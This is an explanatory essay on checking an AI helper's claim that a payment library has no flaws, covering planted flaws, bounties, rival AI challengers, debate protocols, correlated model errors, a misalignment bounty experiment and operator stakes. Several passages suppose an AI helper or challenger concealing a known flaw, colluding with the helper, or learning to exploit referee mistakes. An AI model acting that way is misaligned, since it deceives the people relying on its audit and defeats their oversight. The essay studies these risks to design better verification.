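The scheme works only if verifiers cannot predict when a forced error will occur. The solver prepares a right and a wrong answer and publishes a digital fingerprint of each. A secret number the solver chose earlier and the next block on the blockchain together determine which answer to submit. Verifiers learn the secret only after deciding whether to challenge. If somebody challenges a forced error, the solver reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets a correct result.

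Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that to fund this checking, customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation itself. If verifiers choose tasks at random, with an average of five per task, any given task has a better than 99% chance of being checked at least once. One check is enough in Truebit, because a verifier who repeats the computation will see any error, but the payment library needs about 46 searches for even a 90% chance of detection.

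A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), drops the forced errors and jackpots. It has several solvers submit answers and resolves any disagreement between them. Unlike a lazy verifier, a solver cannot do nothing.

### Flags that only real checking reveals

A client can also test for laziness without planting errors. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes a blockchain whose miners train machine-learning models instead of solving Bitcoin's useless puzzles. Each miner trains a model in stages, and a small group of verifiers retrains some randomly chosen stages to see whether they get the same result.

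For each stage, the miner secretly draws a flag of 0, 1 or 2, with 0 the most likely. The flag changes the random numbers used in training, but the training is valid whichever flag is drawn. A verifier has to report the flag, which it can learn only by retraining the stage with flag 0 and, if the result does not match, trying another. Correctly reporting a 1 or 2 earns extra pay. The miner commits to its flags in advance and reveals them after the verifiers report. If a report does not match the revealed flag, other verifiers retrain the stage to determine whether the miner cheated or the verifier was lazy, and the guilty party pays a penalty.

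This avoids the result of Zhao and colleagues because verifiers now report more than pass or fail. But the flags must be common. If 10% of stages carry a 1 or 2, a verifier who reports 0 for five stages without looking goes undetected 59% of the time. If half the stages do, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, the chance falls to 3%.

The flags slightly weaken the check on the miner. To save effort, a verifier who has ruled out 0 and one other flag reports the remaining flag without testing it. A miner who claims a 1 or 2 for a stage it never trained therefore has a 50% chance of going undetected. Over five checked stages, that chance falls to 1 in 32. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, a penalty of about 3% of the task's pay is then enough to make honest training the better choice. Cao and colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

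For the payment library, a planted flaw would be a better test of challengers than a harmless marker, because finding it requires the same kind of work as finding a real flaw. The client could scatter markers through the source code and ask challengers to report them, but a challenger could collect them with a text search and understand none of the code. Still, a marker missing from a challenger's report would suggest that the challenger hadn't opened the file, which is useful to know because the models that Smyth and colleagues tested hardly ever reported defects in lines they had not read.

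### One planted flaw in the payment library

The client plants a flaw, a way to run code, in the test machine's copy of the library but not in the version that shops use. A challenger who searches the copy then has a chance of winning a prize, no matter how unlikely a real flaw is.

The planted flaw could be so easy that everyone who searches finds it, with the client awarding the prize to one of them at random. In the crowd model of Gersbach and colleagues, a prize of about $46,000 would then attract 46 searchers at $1,000 each, who together would have a 90% chance of finding a real flaw if there is one. If the chance that a real flaw exists is m = 1%, a reward for finding a real flaw would have to be $5.1 million to attract the same crowd.

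The expected payout is about $46,000 with or without the planted flaw, so planting one does not make searching cheaper. But with a planted flaw, the client needs only $46,000 in hand, and challengers don't have to agree on m. Each searcher also gets about a 2% chance of $46,000 instead of a 0.02% chance of $5.1 million, which should appeal to more people.

Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted flaw is enough. A planted flaw helps the client only by attracting searchers, and a dollar offered for an easy one attracts more searchers than a dollar offered for a hard one. So a client that has planted several flaws can move the prize money for all of them to the easiest without losing anything.

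They also prove that a planted flaw helps only if the client wants more searchers than it could afford to attract with rewards for real flaws. This is more likely when finding a flaw is worth a lot, when a flaw probably exists or when the budget is small. With m = 20%, a possible $1 million breach and a budget of $100,000, the client would like 46 searchers, but no reward it can afford for a real flaw attracts any. A planted flaw attracts all 46 for $46,000. At m = 1%, the same 46 searches would prevent an expected loss of only $9,000, and they would be worth buying only if a breach cost more than $5.1 million.

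This calculation probably undervalues planted flaws, because it treats m as fixed. The verifier's dilemma arises because the helper can relax once nobody searches. If a planted flaw attracts 46 searchers regardless of the helper's reputation, the helper has a 90% chance of being caught each time it leaves a flaw. Careful work and regular checking can then both continue, as long as the helper loses something when a challenger succeeds.

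Challengers must also believe that the planted flaw exists. If nobody finds it, they might suspect that the client invented it to get free searches. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment to the altered code before the round and opening it afterwards. A notary could also vouch for the flaw. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing why, could convince challengers at the start without telling them where to look, but such proofs are still hard to build for practical software.

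A more basic problem is that if the library is public, a challenger can find the planted flaw by comparing the test copy with the published version line by line. To prevent this, the client would have to withhold the original until the round ends, which is possible for a new release but not for version 4.2 if shops already have it.

### Estimating detection from planted flaws

Planted flaws also let the client estimate P. If it plants 20 flaws and challengers successfully report 18, the estimate is 90%. With m = 20%, the remaining doubt after a round that turns up no real flaw is then 2.4%.

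Twenty plants give only a rough estimate. If they are independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for P runs from 68% to 99%, so the remaining doubt could be from 0.3% to 7.3%. Reducing the doubt from 20% to 1% requires a P of about 96%. To be 95% confident of that, the client would need 74 plants, and challengers would have to find all of them. Even this is optimistic, because the same people search for every plant, so the results are not really independent.

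A single easy plant, which is enough to attract searchers, is therefore nearly useless for measurement. The client can do both by planting 20 flaws, each as hard to find as a real one. In the crowd model, prizes of about $2,600 each would attract the same 46 searchers at the same expected cost. Someone would still have to write 20 convincing flaws that don't interfere with one another.

Gersbach and colleagues suggest two simpler uses for planted flaws. First, the number of people who report a plant indicates how many are searching. If each searcher has a 50% chance of finding a plant and 10 people report it, about 20 are probably searching, and together they would have about a 64% chance of finding a flaw with q = 5%. Second, the client can start by reviewing reports from people who have found a plant. This could save referees a lot of time, since a 2017 study they cite found that fewer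 than a quarter of the reports on major bounty platforms were valid.

### Plants that are too easy

These estimates are reliable only to the extent that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose nine people search, and each has a 50% chance of finding any given plant but only a 5% chance of finding a real flaw. They will find 99.8% of the plants, and the client will calculate that the chance a real flaw remains is about 0.05%. But the chance that all nine will miss a real flaw is 63%, so the chance that one remains is actually 13.6%.

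The client could make its planted flaws more realistic by restoring old ones that the library's developers have since repaired. But somebody found each of those flaws, so they are probably easier to find than those still undiscovered. An AI challenger may also have seen the repairs in its training data. Nor can the client plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. For example, before July 2022, no set of planted weaknesses in SIKE could have measured the chance of discovering Castryck and Decru's attack.

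### Searchers who stop at the plant

A challenger may stop after finding the planted flaw, whereas the crowd model assumes that each $1,000 search covers every flaw at once. Suppose finding the plant takes $100 of work and finding a real flaw takes the full $1,000. The $46,000 prize will then attract about 460 people who spend $100 each. A real flaw has only a 1% chance of existing, and if it does, another $900 of work gives a challenger at most a 5% chance of finding it. Even with a $100,000 reward for a real flaw, the expected return on that work is at most $50, so challengers stop there. The client pays for $46,000 of search and learns almost nothing about deep flaws.

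Planting a flaw costs the client little in this model. If the planted flaw is as hard to find as a real one, the prize has to rise only from $46,000 to about $51,000 to attract the same 46 searchers. The expected payout stays the same, because there is a 10% chance that nobody finds the planted flaw. The client can also keep the number of planted flaws secret and announce the winners only when the round closes, so that nobody has a reason to stop once someone finds a flaw.

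### Finders who keep the real flaw

A prize for finding the plant pays people to search, but it doesn't pay them to report a real flaw. If the client spends its whole budget on that prize, it may fund a search that uncovers a real flaw, which the finder then sells to a criminal. The client can't detect this by measuring how many plants are reported, because a plant exists only on the test machine, so nobody can sell it to a criminal and finders will report it. If finders report 98% of the plants they find but only 10% of the real flaws, the client may estimate P at 90% when the true figure for real flaws is 9%.

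Paying the same reward for planted and real flaws helps, especially if finders cannot tell them apart. Suppose the client plants one flaw that is as hard to find as a real one and offers $51,000 for either. At m = 1%, a found flaw is about 99% likely to be the planted one, so a thief who would pay $1 million for a real flaw should offer only about $10,000 for it. The finder does better to report it, which is worth about $20,000 to her after allowing for rivals who may have found it too.

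At m = 20%, the flaw has a one in six chance of being real. The thief could then offer about $167,000, and the finder would do better to sell. Not knowing whether a flaw was planted therefore mainly protects libraries that are probably sound already. The finder can also remove this uncertainty if she breaks the law by trying her request on a real shop's server, where only a real flaw would work.

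## Rival AI systems as challengers

The client can also open the round to rival AI challengers, which are AI systems that gain something only if they produce a valid counterexample to the helper's claim. A critic gets the same reward whether or not it finds a flaw, so a report that it found none may be just a second claim that no flaw remains. A rival gains nothing from such a report, but it has a reason to pass off harmless code as a flaw.

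### Two teams with opposite goals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using this rivalry when the person in charge understands less than the AI systems do. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* presents the idea as a story about an employer whose staff are much smarter than she is. She wants them to design an AI, but she cannot learn by testing it whether the design is good or only looks good while she is watching. She therefore hires two teams. She rewards team A if she accepts its proposal, and team B if it convinces her that the proposal is bad.

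A clever team B could find fault with anything, so Christiano adds some rules. B has to find a significant flaw, not just a possible improvement. A can rebut the criticism or repair the proposal. The employer can also declare a tie, in which case she neither uses the proposal nor rewards B. She might do this if B insists that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain.

In the payment-library round, the client could declare a tie when a challenger points to alarming code but cannot make it run a command. The client would then postpone the release and keep the reward. This rule is hard on challengers like Guninski, who found flaws in qmail that nobody turned into a working attack for fifteen years, but it stops challengers from profiting from scaremongering.

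The rewards must be large enough that both teams care more about winning than about which proposal the employer adopts. If A's proposal fails, a new team should write the next one, because A could otherwise earn more by failing first.

Christiano also considers whether A should aim for proposals that sound good or for proposals that survive B's criticism. He prefers the first if it works, because a proposal designed to survive B may contain flaws that B cannot explain. One compromise is to add a better-equipped team C that attacks whatever survives B, without its verdict affecting A's reward. The client therefore has a reason to keep at least one challenger out of the helper's training, since a helper trained against a single challenger could learn to leave only the flaws that this challenger misses.

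### Debates about alleged flaws

An alleged flaw can be mistaken, and so can the rebuttal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns such disputes into a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner.

Suppose the challenger claims that a very long cardholder name overflows the memory reserved for it. The helper replies that an earlier function shortens all names. The challenger replies that refunds skip this function. The judge now has to check only whether refunds skip the function, not the whole library.

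The possible allegations and replies form a huge tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both sides always choose their strongest reply. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. After 20 halvings, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

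If two rival AI systems debate with perfect play, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. A judge who only checks a single answer is limited to NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing in each setting. In their own small experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a simple classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

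Debate adds little when a program can settle the dispute. It could help more with disputes that no program can settle, such as whether qmail's memory assumption was reasonable. It could also let the helper argue for its claim that no flaw remains, while the challenger attacks individual steps of the argument.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate has a serious weakness, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their *Debate update* (2020) describes debates on physics problems in which some people had to defend wrong answers. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing an error that neither side could find.

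Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Fast tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which, because being able to do so would let her factor the number. She can only reply that there must be an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about her correct proof, so the judge hears similar complaints from both.

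Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since factoring is obviously harder than testing for primes. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from long, honest ones.

Suppose the helper argues that the payment library is safe because each of its 300 functions is safe. An attacker then breaks into a shop that uses the library, and the shop's logs show that the attacker's command came through the library but not how. Both sides now know that the argument contains an error. A judge who checks ten functions at random has a 97% chance of missing the flawed one. A bounty that pays only for a reproducible request would reward nobody, because the logs don't show how to reproduce the attack.

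An AI often cannot write out every step for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a version a human could follow may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough that checking steps at random would find an error, or if it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. A claim that none of 300 functions has a flaw meets neither condition, because a single flawed function makes it false.

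### The prover-estimator protocol

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a fix that doesn't require the honest side to find the error. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that smaller claim until a human can judge what is left. The prover scores points only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's mistake.

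Suppose the prover falsely claims that a library is sound. The prover splits the library into ten parts, exactly one of which has a flaw, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being flawed. The part the prover picks is probably sound, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that part into ten in the same way, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing from the false argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

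Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. The first protects the client from false claims. For any dishonest prover, some estimator with not much more computing power keeps the prover's average score low, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

The second result is that an honest prover can win, but only under two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, for example, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable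 argument, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones.

Claims that no flaw remains do badly on this measure. If a library has ten parts, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, and no two are ever flawed together, the chance that the library has a flaw is 10%. That makes ρ 10, and in general ρ equals the number of parts, its highest possible value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their protocol beats writing out the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, so they promise no saving for a helper that vouches for the payment library part by part. Such a helper would also have to know whether each part is sound, which is what the client doubts.

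The result is purely theoretical so far, and an earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition.

### Copies that miss the same flaws

The client could instead skip the arguments and run many AI challengers directly on the code. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same flaws. If a model can find 60% of possible flaws, however often it runs, then unlimited copies that find nothing lower a 20% chance of a remaining flaw only to 9.1%. Adding a second, independent model that can also find 60% lowers it to 3.8%, because the two together miss 16% of flaws. If the second model can find only 30% of what the first misses, the chance is 6.5%.

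Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, provide the best measurement of this overlap. They ran 24 combinations of models and supporting software, twice each, on the code of a real product whose flaws were not yet public. The runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found 160 (60.4%) in its two runs. On average, one run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two.

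Of the 265 flaws, 38 were found by only one model, so the models complemented one another. But their successes were far from independent, because most models found the same easy flaws and missed the same hard ones. Given the models' average success rates, only about one flaw would have been found by only one model if all the flaws had been equally easy to find and the models' successes had been unrelated.

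The 60.4% also overstates how much GLM-5.3 finds, because it is a share of only the flaws that at least one model found. Galea Curmi and Wilde's full set of confirmed findings, which includes ordinary bugs, has 65 that none of these 48 runs found, and nobody knows how many more remain undiscovered.

A second model may also help simply because it is a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of AI-written code and text that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's skill may explain the gain. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that wrote the material.

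Some evidence suggests that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different developers. This suggests that buying two top models may add less variety than the client expects, although choosing the same wrong answer isn't the same as overlooking the same flaw.

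*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each missed some of the defects that researchers had planted in a set of instructions for AI agents, but together they found them all. Planted defects are ones somebody has already thought of, though, so the result doesn't show whether the models would find flaws nobody had anticipated.

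Models can also agree on a flaw that isn't there. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a report of a vulnerability in cryptographic code, and a single test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. The client should therefore have a referee run the exploit rather than accept agreement among challengers.

### Flaws that people found

Comparing models with each other cannot reveal flaws that all of them miss, so researchers need flaws that people found by other means. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) used 120 flaws from human audit contests covering 40 smart contract projects. The best of 26 combinations of models and software found 57 of the flaws, or 47.5%. On one project, none of the 26 found any of the known flaws. The researchers also collected 22 real attacks that took place after the release of all the models, so the models could not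 have read about them in training. The best model identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Today's models are stronger and would presumably score higher, but these results show that adding more models of the same generation can still leave flaws that people could find.

The flaws at Airbnb came from bounty hunters, outside testers and staff. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri identified four groups that all three of their models consistently missed:

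- errors in business logic and ways to exhaust a server's resources
- known vulnerabilities in outside components
- leaks of data that the code doesn't mark as sensitive
- long paths that carry a user's input through several services to a dangerous operation

The last group could easily include a way to run code on a payment server. A second model did help with the unsafe call. GPT-5.5 read that call three times without reporting it, but Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged calls of this kind.

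*QuiLL* (2025) found a similar pattern in publicly known vulnerabilities. The models mostly detected the same ones, and there were several others that no model explained correctly. The security firm zkSecurity reports in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that its AI auditors found real flaws in several cryptographic libraries but missed some that its staff found later. The firm gives no numbers, but it sells an AI auditor, so it has little reason to exaggerate the misses.

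The models in these tests got no reward for finding a flaw, so they were critics rather than rivals. A reward might lead a model's operator to pay for a longer search, but it wouldn't help with flaws that the model cannot recognise. It could still make the challengers more varied. If hundreds of operators run the same model, they find the same flaws and compete for one reward. An operator with an unusual model, or with human experts, is more likely to find a flaw that nobody else reports. The client can strengthen this incentive by keeping the reward open after the popular models have finished.

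### What it means to pay an AI

A human challenger can spend $100,000, but it is less obvious what a reward does for an AI system. One kind of reward is a score used in training. A developer runs many practice rounds, gives the model a high score for each valid counterexample, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model receives these rewards before it searches the payment library. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that trained debaters can answer questions directly, without holding a debate each time. Training requires practice rounds with reliable rulings, such as rounds with planted flaws or programming problems like those in the solver-auditor experiment. If the referee makes mistakes in practice, the model may learn to write reports that exploit them.

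The client could also pay the firm that operates the challenger. The firm then decides whether a search is worth its cost, which model to use and how many copies to run. The money has no direct effect on the model. Suppose the model finds a flaw but leaves it out of its report, perhaps because of an agreement with the helper. Raising the reward from $100,000 to $1 million gives the firm a reason to replace or retrain the model, but it gives the model no reason to report the flaw.

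Finally, the client or developer could promise the model something it appears to want, such as computing time or a donation to a cause. This can work only if the model believes the promise and has preferences that influence its behaviour. The client or developer must also be able to verify the work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers AI systems doing safety research that people cannot follow closely, so the systems might get what they want without cooperating. It recommends satisfying those of their wants that take few resources to satisfy, so that they can concentrate on the research rather than on maximising their reward.

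Satisfying an AI's easily met wants is nearly the opposite of offering a bounty, which rewards only results. Rewarding a challenger for results makes sense because a program can check them. The case for satisfying easily met wants is stronger for the helper, because nobody can verify its report that no flaw remains.

### A bounty for reporting misalignment

In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) asked 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they were misaligned, roughly meaning that their goals or behaviour conflicted with what people want from them, and offered them money for evidence. They reasoned that a misaligned AI with little chance of escaping human control might prefer a guaranteed reward to a risky escape attempt. They offered immediate payment rather than payment in the distant future because they thought models would find it easier to trust. They also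 published their payments to build a record of keeping their word.

Every model answered the same prompt five times. The prompt described a pool of $100, which Finlinson and West would divide according to how important and compelling each model's evidence was. Evidence of scheming, or of problems unknown to researchers, would score higher. Each model had to state whether it was misaligned, give its evidence and say how it wanted to use the money.

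Two models, both from Google, reported misalignment. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported in one of its five answers that users could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems in all five of its answers, including that it made up facts and could write propaganda. It also described its interest in the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. Finlinson and West accepted all six reports as valid but relatively minor and split the money equally between them.

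They then tried to spend it according to the models' requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash's request was for tests of its own biases, so they ran a standard stereotype test on it. It scored 68, where 50 means no bias and higher scores mean a preference for stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's request was for a donation to alignment research, and three of its answers named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received the money.

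The experiment provides little evidence that the bounty uncovered anything hidden. The reported problems were mostly familiar, and the claim about scheming came in response to a prompt that offered more money for evidence of scheming. Answers from some OpenAI and Anthropic models described similar failings of their own but labeled them imperfections rather than misalignment. The difference between developers may only reflect how each trains its models to use the word "misalignment".

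The reward may not have affected the models' answers. In trial runs, Finlinson and West told the models that they would not actually receive a reward, and the answers seemed similar. They did not compare different amounts. They also could not check whether the twelve models that denied being misaligned were right. Each denial was a claim that no flaw existed, and the prompt offered outsiders no reward for refuting it.

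A client could similarly offer to pay the payment-library helper for disclosing any flaw it left out of its report. A program could check such a disclosure much more easily than a confession of misalignment. But the offer would give the helper a reason to hold back flaws and sell them to the client later, much as Christiano's team A could profit from a failed proposal. To avoid this, the client must pay less for a late disclosure than for a flaw included in the original report.

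## The helper's stake and when it is forfeited

The client can penalize the operator for a flaw the helper leaves in, instead of paying the helper to disclose it. The operator puts up a stake and forfeits it if a challenger refutes the helper's claim that no flaw remains. A third party holds the money until the round ends.

The operator hands over a stake in advance and loses it if the claim is shown to be false. A fee pays for the work whether or not the claim is true. A fine also punishes a false claim, but somebody has to collect it afterwards, perhaps from a firm that has gone bankrupt or disappeared.

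Insurance pays clients according to how much they lost. Slashing takes money from the helper's stake if somebody refutes the claim, even if nobody has suffered any damage, and the money need not go to a victim. On the Ethereum blockchain, for example, computers called validators deposit money for the right to help maintain the ledger. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, slashing effectively destroys the money it takes from them.

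Some bonds come closer to insurance. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one for AI agents that cause damage, such as deleting too much of a database. The agent's software first tries to repair the damage, for example from a backup. The bond then pays for the measured damage that remains, up to a maximum, and must be large enough to cover that maximum. The scheme excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers because nobody can credibly measure that harm in advance. A break-in through the payment library could easily involve both, so the client should treat the stake mainly as a deterrent.

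A stake also does not require a blockchain. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule covered the same losses as the blockchain version. The two differed only in whom the parties had to trust.

### Slashing an operator that ran the wrong model

Designers have worked out slashing in most detail for AI computations. A customer pays an operator to run a particular model, but the operator could save money by secretly running a smaller one. *EigenAI* deters this in five steps:

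1. The operator deposits a stake. The customer's request fixes the model, the software versions, the type of GPU (the chip that runs the model) and the seed for any random choices.
2. The operator runs the model and publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt.
3. For a set period, anyone can challenge the result.
4. If somebody does, the members of a committee each repeat the computation and compare their output with the operator's, byte by byte.
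5. If at least two thirds of the votes confirm the operator's output, it stands. Otherwise the operator loses its stake, and the challenger and the committee each get a share.

This works only if honest runs produce identical outputs. Outputs matched in 10,000 test runs on one type of GPU, but outputs from two different types never matched. Everyone who handles a given request must therefore use the same type of GPU.

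*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator and challengers use different hardware. GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently, so honest results vary slightly. The model's owner measures this variation in advance and publishes a tolerance for each operation. The operator and any challenger both put down deposits. If a challenger's output differs from the operator's by more than the tolerance, the operator divides the computation into parts and the challenger picks the first part that looks wrong. They repeat this on the chosen part until a single operation is left. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested.

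If the operator's result for that operation is off by more than rounding could cause, the operator loses. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes using the tighter measured tolerance. In tests, no attack that stayed within the measured tolerances changed a model's answer, and honest runs on 1,000 inputs triggered no disputes.

### How large the stake must be

Neither system needs somebody to check every result. If P is the probability that a cheat loses the stake S, and G is the gain from cheating, then cheating doesn't pay if

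P × S > G.

For example, if cheating saves $10 and leads to slashing 5% of the time, a stake of just over $200 is enough to deter it. This assumes that the cheater keeps the $10 even when caught. *EigenAI* also gives a weaker condition, P × S > (1 − P) × G, for a cheater who gets nothing when caught, which lowers the threshold to $190.

An honest operator may also lose its stake by mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore divide the saving by the difference between two probabilities:

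S > saving / (chance that a cheat loses the stake − chance that an honest operator does).

They add that an honest operator's pay must cover both its costs and its expected loss from mistaken slashing.

That loss should be small when a committee can repeat the work. *EigenAI* promises that honest operators will never be penalised. But its developers found during testing that faulty memory could change an output, and they now require error-correcting memory. Ethereum validators also lost money through an accident in September 2025. SSV Network, whose software many validators use, traced 39 slashings to a maintenance mistake at the company Ankr, which had run the same validators in two places at once. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes that day's slashings to operator error rather than a software fault.

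### Honest misses in the payment library

Repeating a computation reliably exposes a helper who cheated, but no comparable check works for the claim that no flaw remains in the payment library. A careless audit may leave no flaw by luck, a careful one may miss a flaw, and challengers may overlook any flaw that remains.

Suppose a careful audit costs the operator $20,000 more than a careless one and lowers the chance of a remaining flaw from 20% to 5%. The detection probability P is 60%.

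| | Careless audit | Careful audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a flaw remains | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of losing the stake | 12% | 3% |
| Expected loss on a $222,000 stake | $26,700 | $6,700 |

Being careful lowers the chance of losing the stake by nine percentage points. It therefore pays only if 9% of the stake is at least $20,000, which requires a stake of at least about $222,000. If careless work always left a flaw and careful work never did, a stake of about $33,000 would be enough.

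Even a careful operator forfeits $6,700 on average, so it does better to turn the job down unless its fee covers that loss. The client pays this higher fee but gets the $6,700 back on average if forfeited money goes to the client, and gets nothing back if the scheme destroys the money, as Ethereum does. Tying up $222,000 for 90 days also costs the operator about $5,500 if it could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money.

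With P = 10%, the minimum stake rises to $1.33 million. The careful operator's expected loss is still $6,700, but it now comes from a 0.5% chance of losing $1.33 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. The operator also acts on its own estimate of P. If the operator thinks P is 10% when P is really 60%, a $222,000 stake won't make it careful.

Reaching a P of 60% takes about 18 independent searches, and the stake alone won't attract them. Once the helper is careful and m is 5%, a single search has a 0.25% chance of winning. If the winner received the whole $222,000, a search would return about $560 on average, but it costs $1,000. The client would have to plant a flaw or pay for the searches some other way.

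One way to protect careful helpers is to take their stakes less readily. *TRUST* (2025), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI models, assumes that honest human auditors sometimes make mistakes. It penalises a wrong vote only some of the time, and less often if the auditor has a good record. For the payment library, this leniency would weaken the deterrent for helpers with good records, whose work the client is least inclined to check.

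The client could instead use the helper's activity logs to decide how much of the stake the operator loses. The operator would lose all of it if the helper never opened the file containing the flaw, and only part of it otherwise. This would catch helpers that skip files, as many models did in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, but not a helper that opens every file and reads carelessly.

### Narrower claims, refused jobs and missing capital

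The easiest way for an operator to protect its stake is to claim less. The audit firm Zellic staked up to 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, on its audit of the Ante protocol. The stake covered two specific properties that should never fail, not the absence of all flaws. A helper could similarly vouch only for the files it read, or only for servers with a certain memory limit. This may be more honest than a sweeping claim, but the operator would lose no money if a flaw turned up anywhere else. The client should therefore set the scope before operators bid.

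Operators will also avoid software that is hard to audit. Suppose a second library is so complex that the same $20,000 of extra care lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 15%. The minimum stake is then about $667,000, and a careful operator expects to lose $60,000 of it. Few clients would pay a fee that covers this loss, so the software that most needs a careful audit may not get one backed by a stake.

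Stakes also favor operators with more money. An operator with 50 audits open at once needs $11 million in stakes. It can expect to lose one or two stakes even if it is always careful, but it can plan for that. A newcomer with a single audit faces a 3% chance of losing $222,000 and may not have that much, however good its helper is. Under the scheme of Bindschaedler and colleagues, a third party can post the bond instead. For the payment library, such a backer would presumably charge for the risk and want to check the helper's work.

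An auditor's capital can fall far short of the loss from a flaw it missed. In March 2023 an attacker took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service that the audit firm Sherlock had examined and agreed to cover against losses. Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million, about 2% of the loss. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock called this the first time a crypto auditor had paid back millions for a missed vulnerability. The attacker ignored a $500,000 bounty that Sherlock had offered for critical flaws in Euler.

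The payment left Sherlock with $2.9 million. DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%* reports that Sherlock was then providing $16.5 million of cover to almost a dozen services. If several audits draw on the same reserve, the first large claim can leave little to cover the others. A client should therefore ask for a stake that backs only its own audit.

Sherlock had itself bought cover, which offset 25% of the payout, according to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*. Such cover protects an honest operator from ruin but also reduces how much an operator stands to lose. If an insurer bears a quarter of any slashing, the payment-library operator must deposit about $296,000 to have $222,000 of its own money at risk.

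A stake can also help the client choose between helpers. Suppose the client offers a bonus of $11,100, or 5% of the stake, to any operator who deposits $222,000. An operator whose audits leave a flaw 5% of the time gains $4,400 on average by accepting, while one whose audits leave a flaw 20% of the time loses $15,600. If both operators know their own flaw rates, only the first should accept.

### A helper that knows of a flaw

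A helper that finds a flaw and leaves it out of its report has a 60% chance of losing its stake, because the flaw certainly exists. With a stake of $222,000, the expected loss is about $133,000. That is a strong deterrent if the helper only wanted to avoid writing up the flaw. If a thief would pay $1 million for the flaw, the stake must exceed $1.67 million, because the expected loss, P × S, has to be greater than the payment, G. If the thief pays only for a flaw that survives the round, the weaker condition applies and a stake of about $670,000 is enough.

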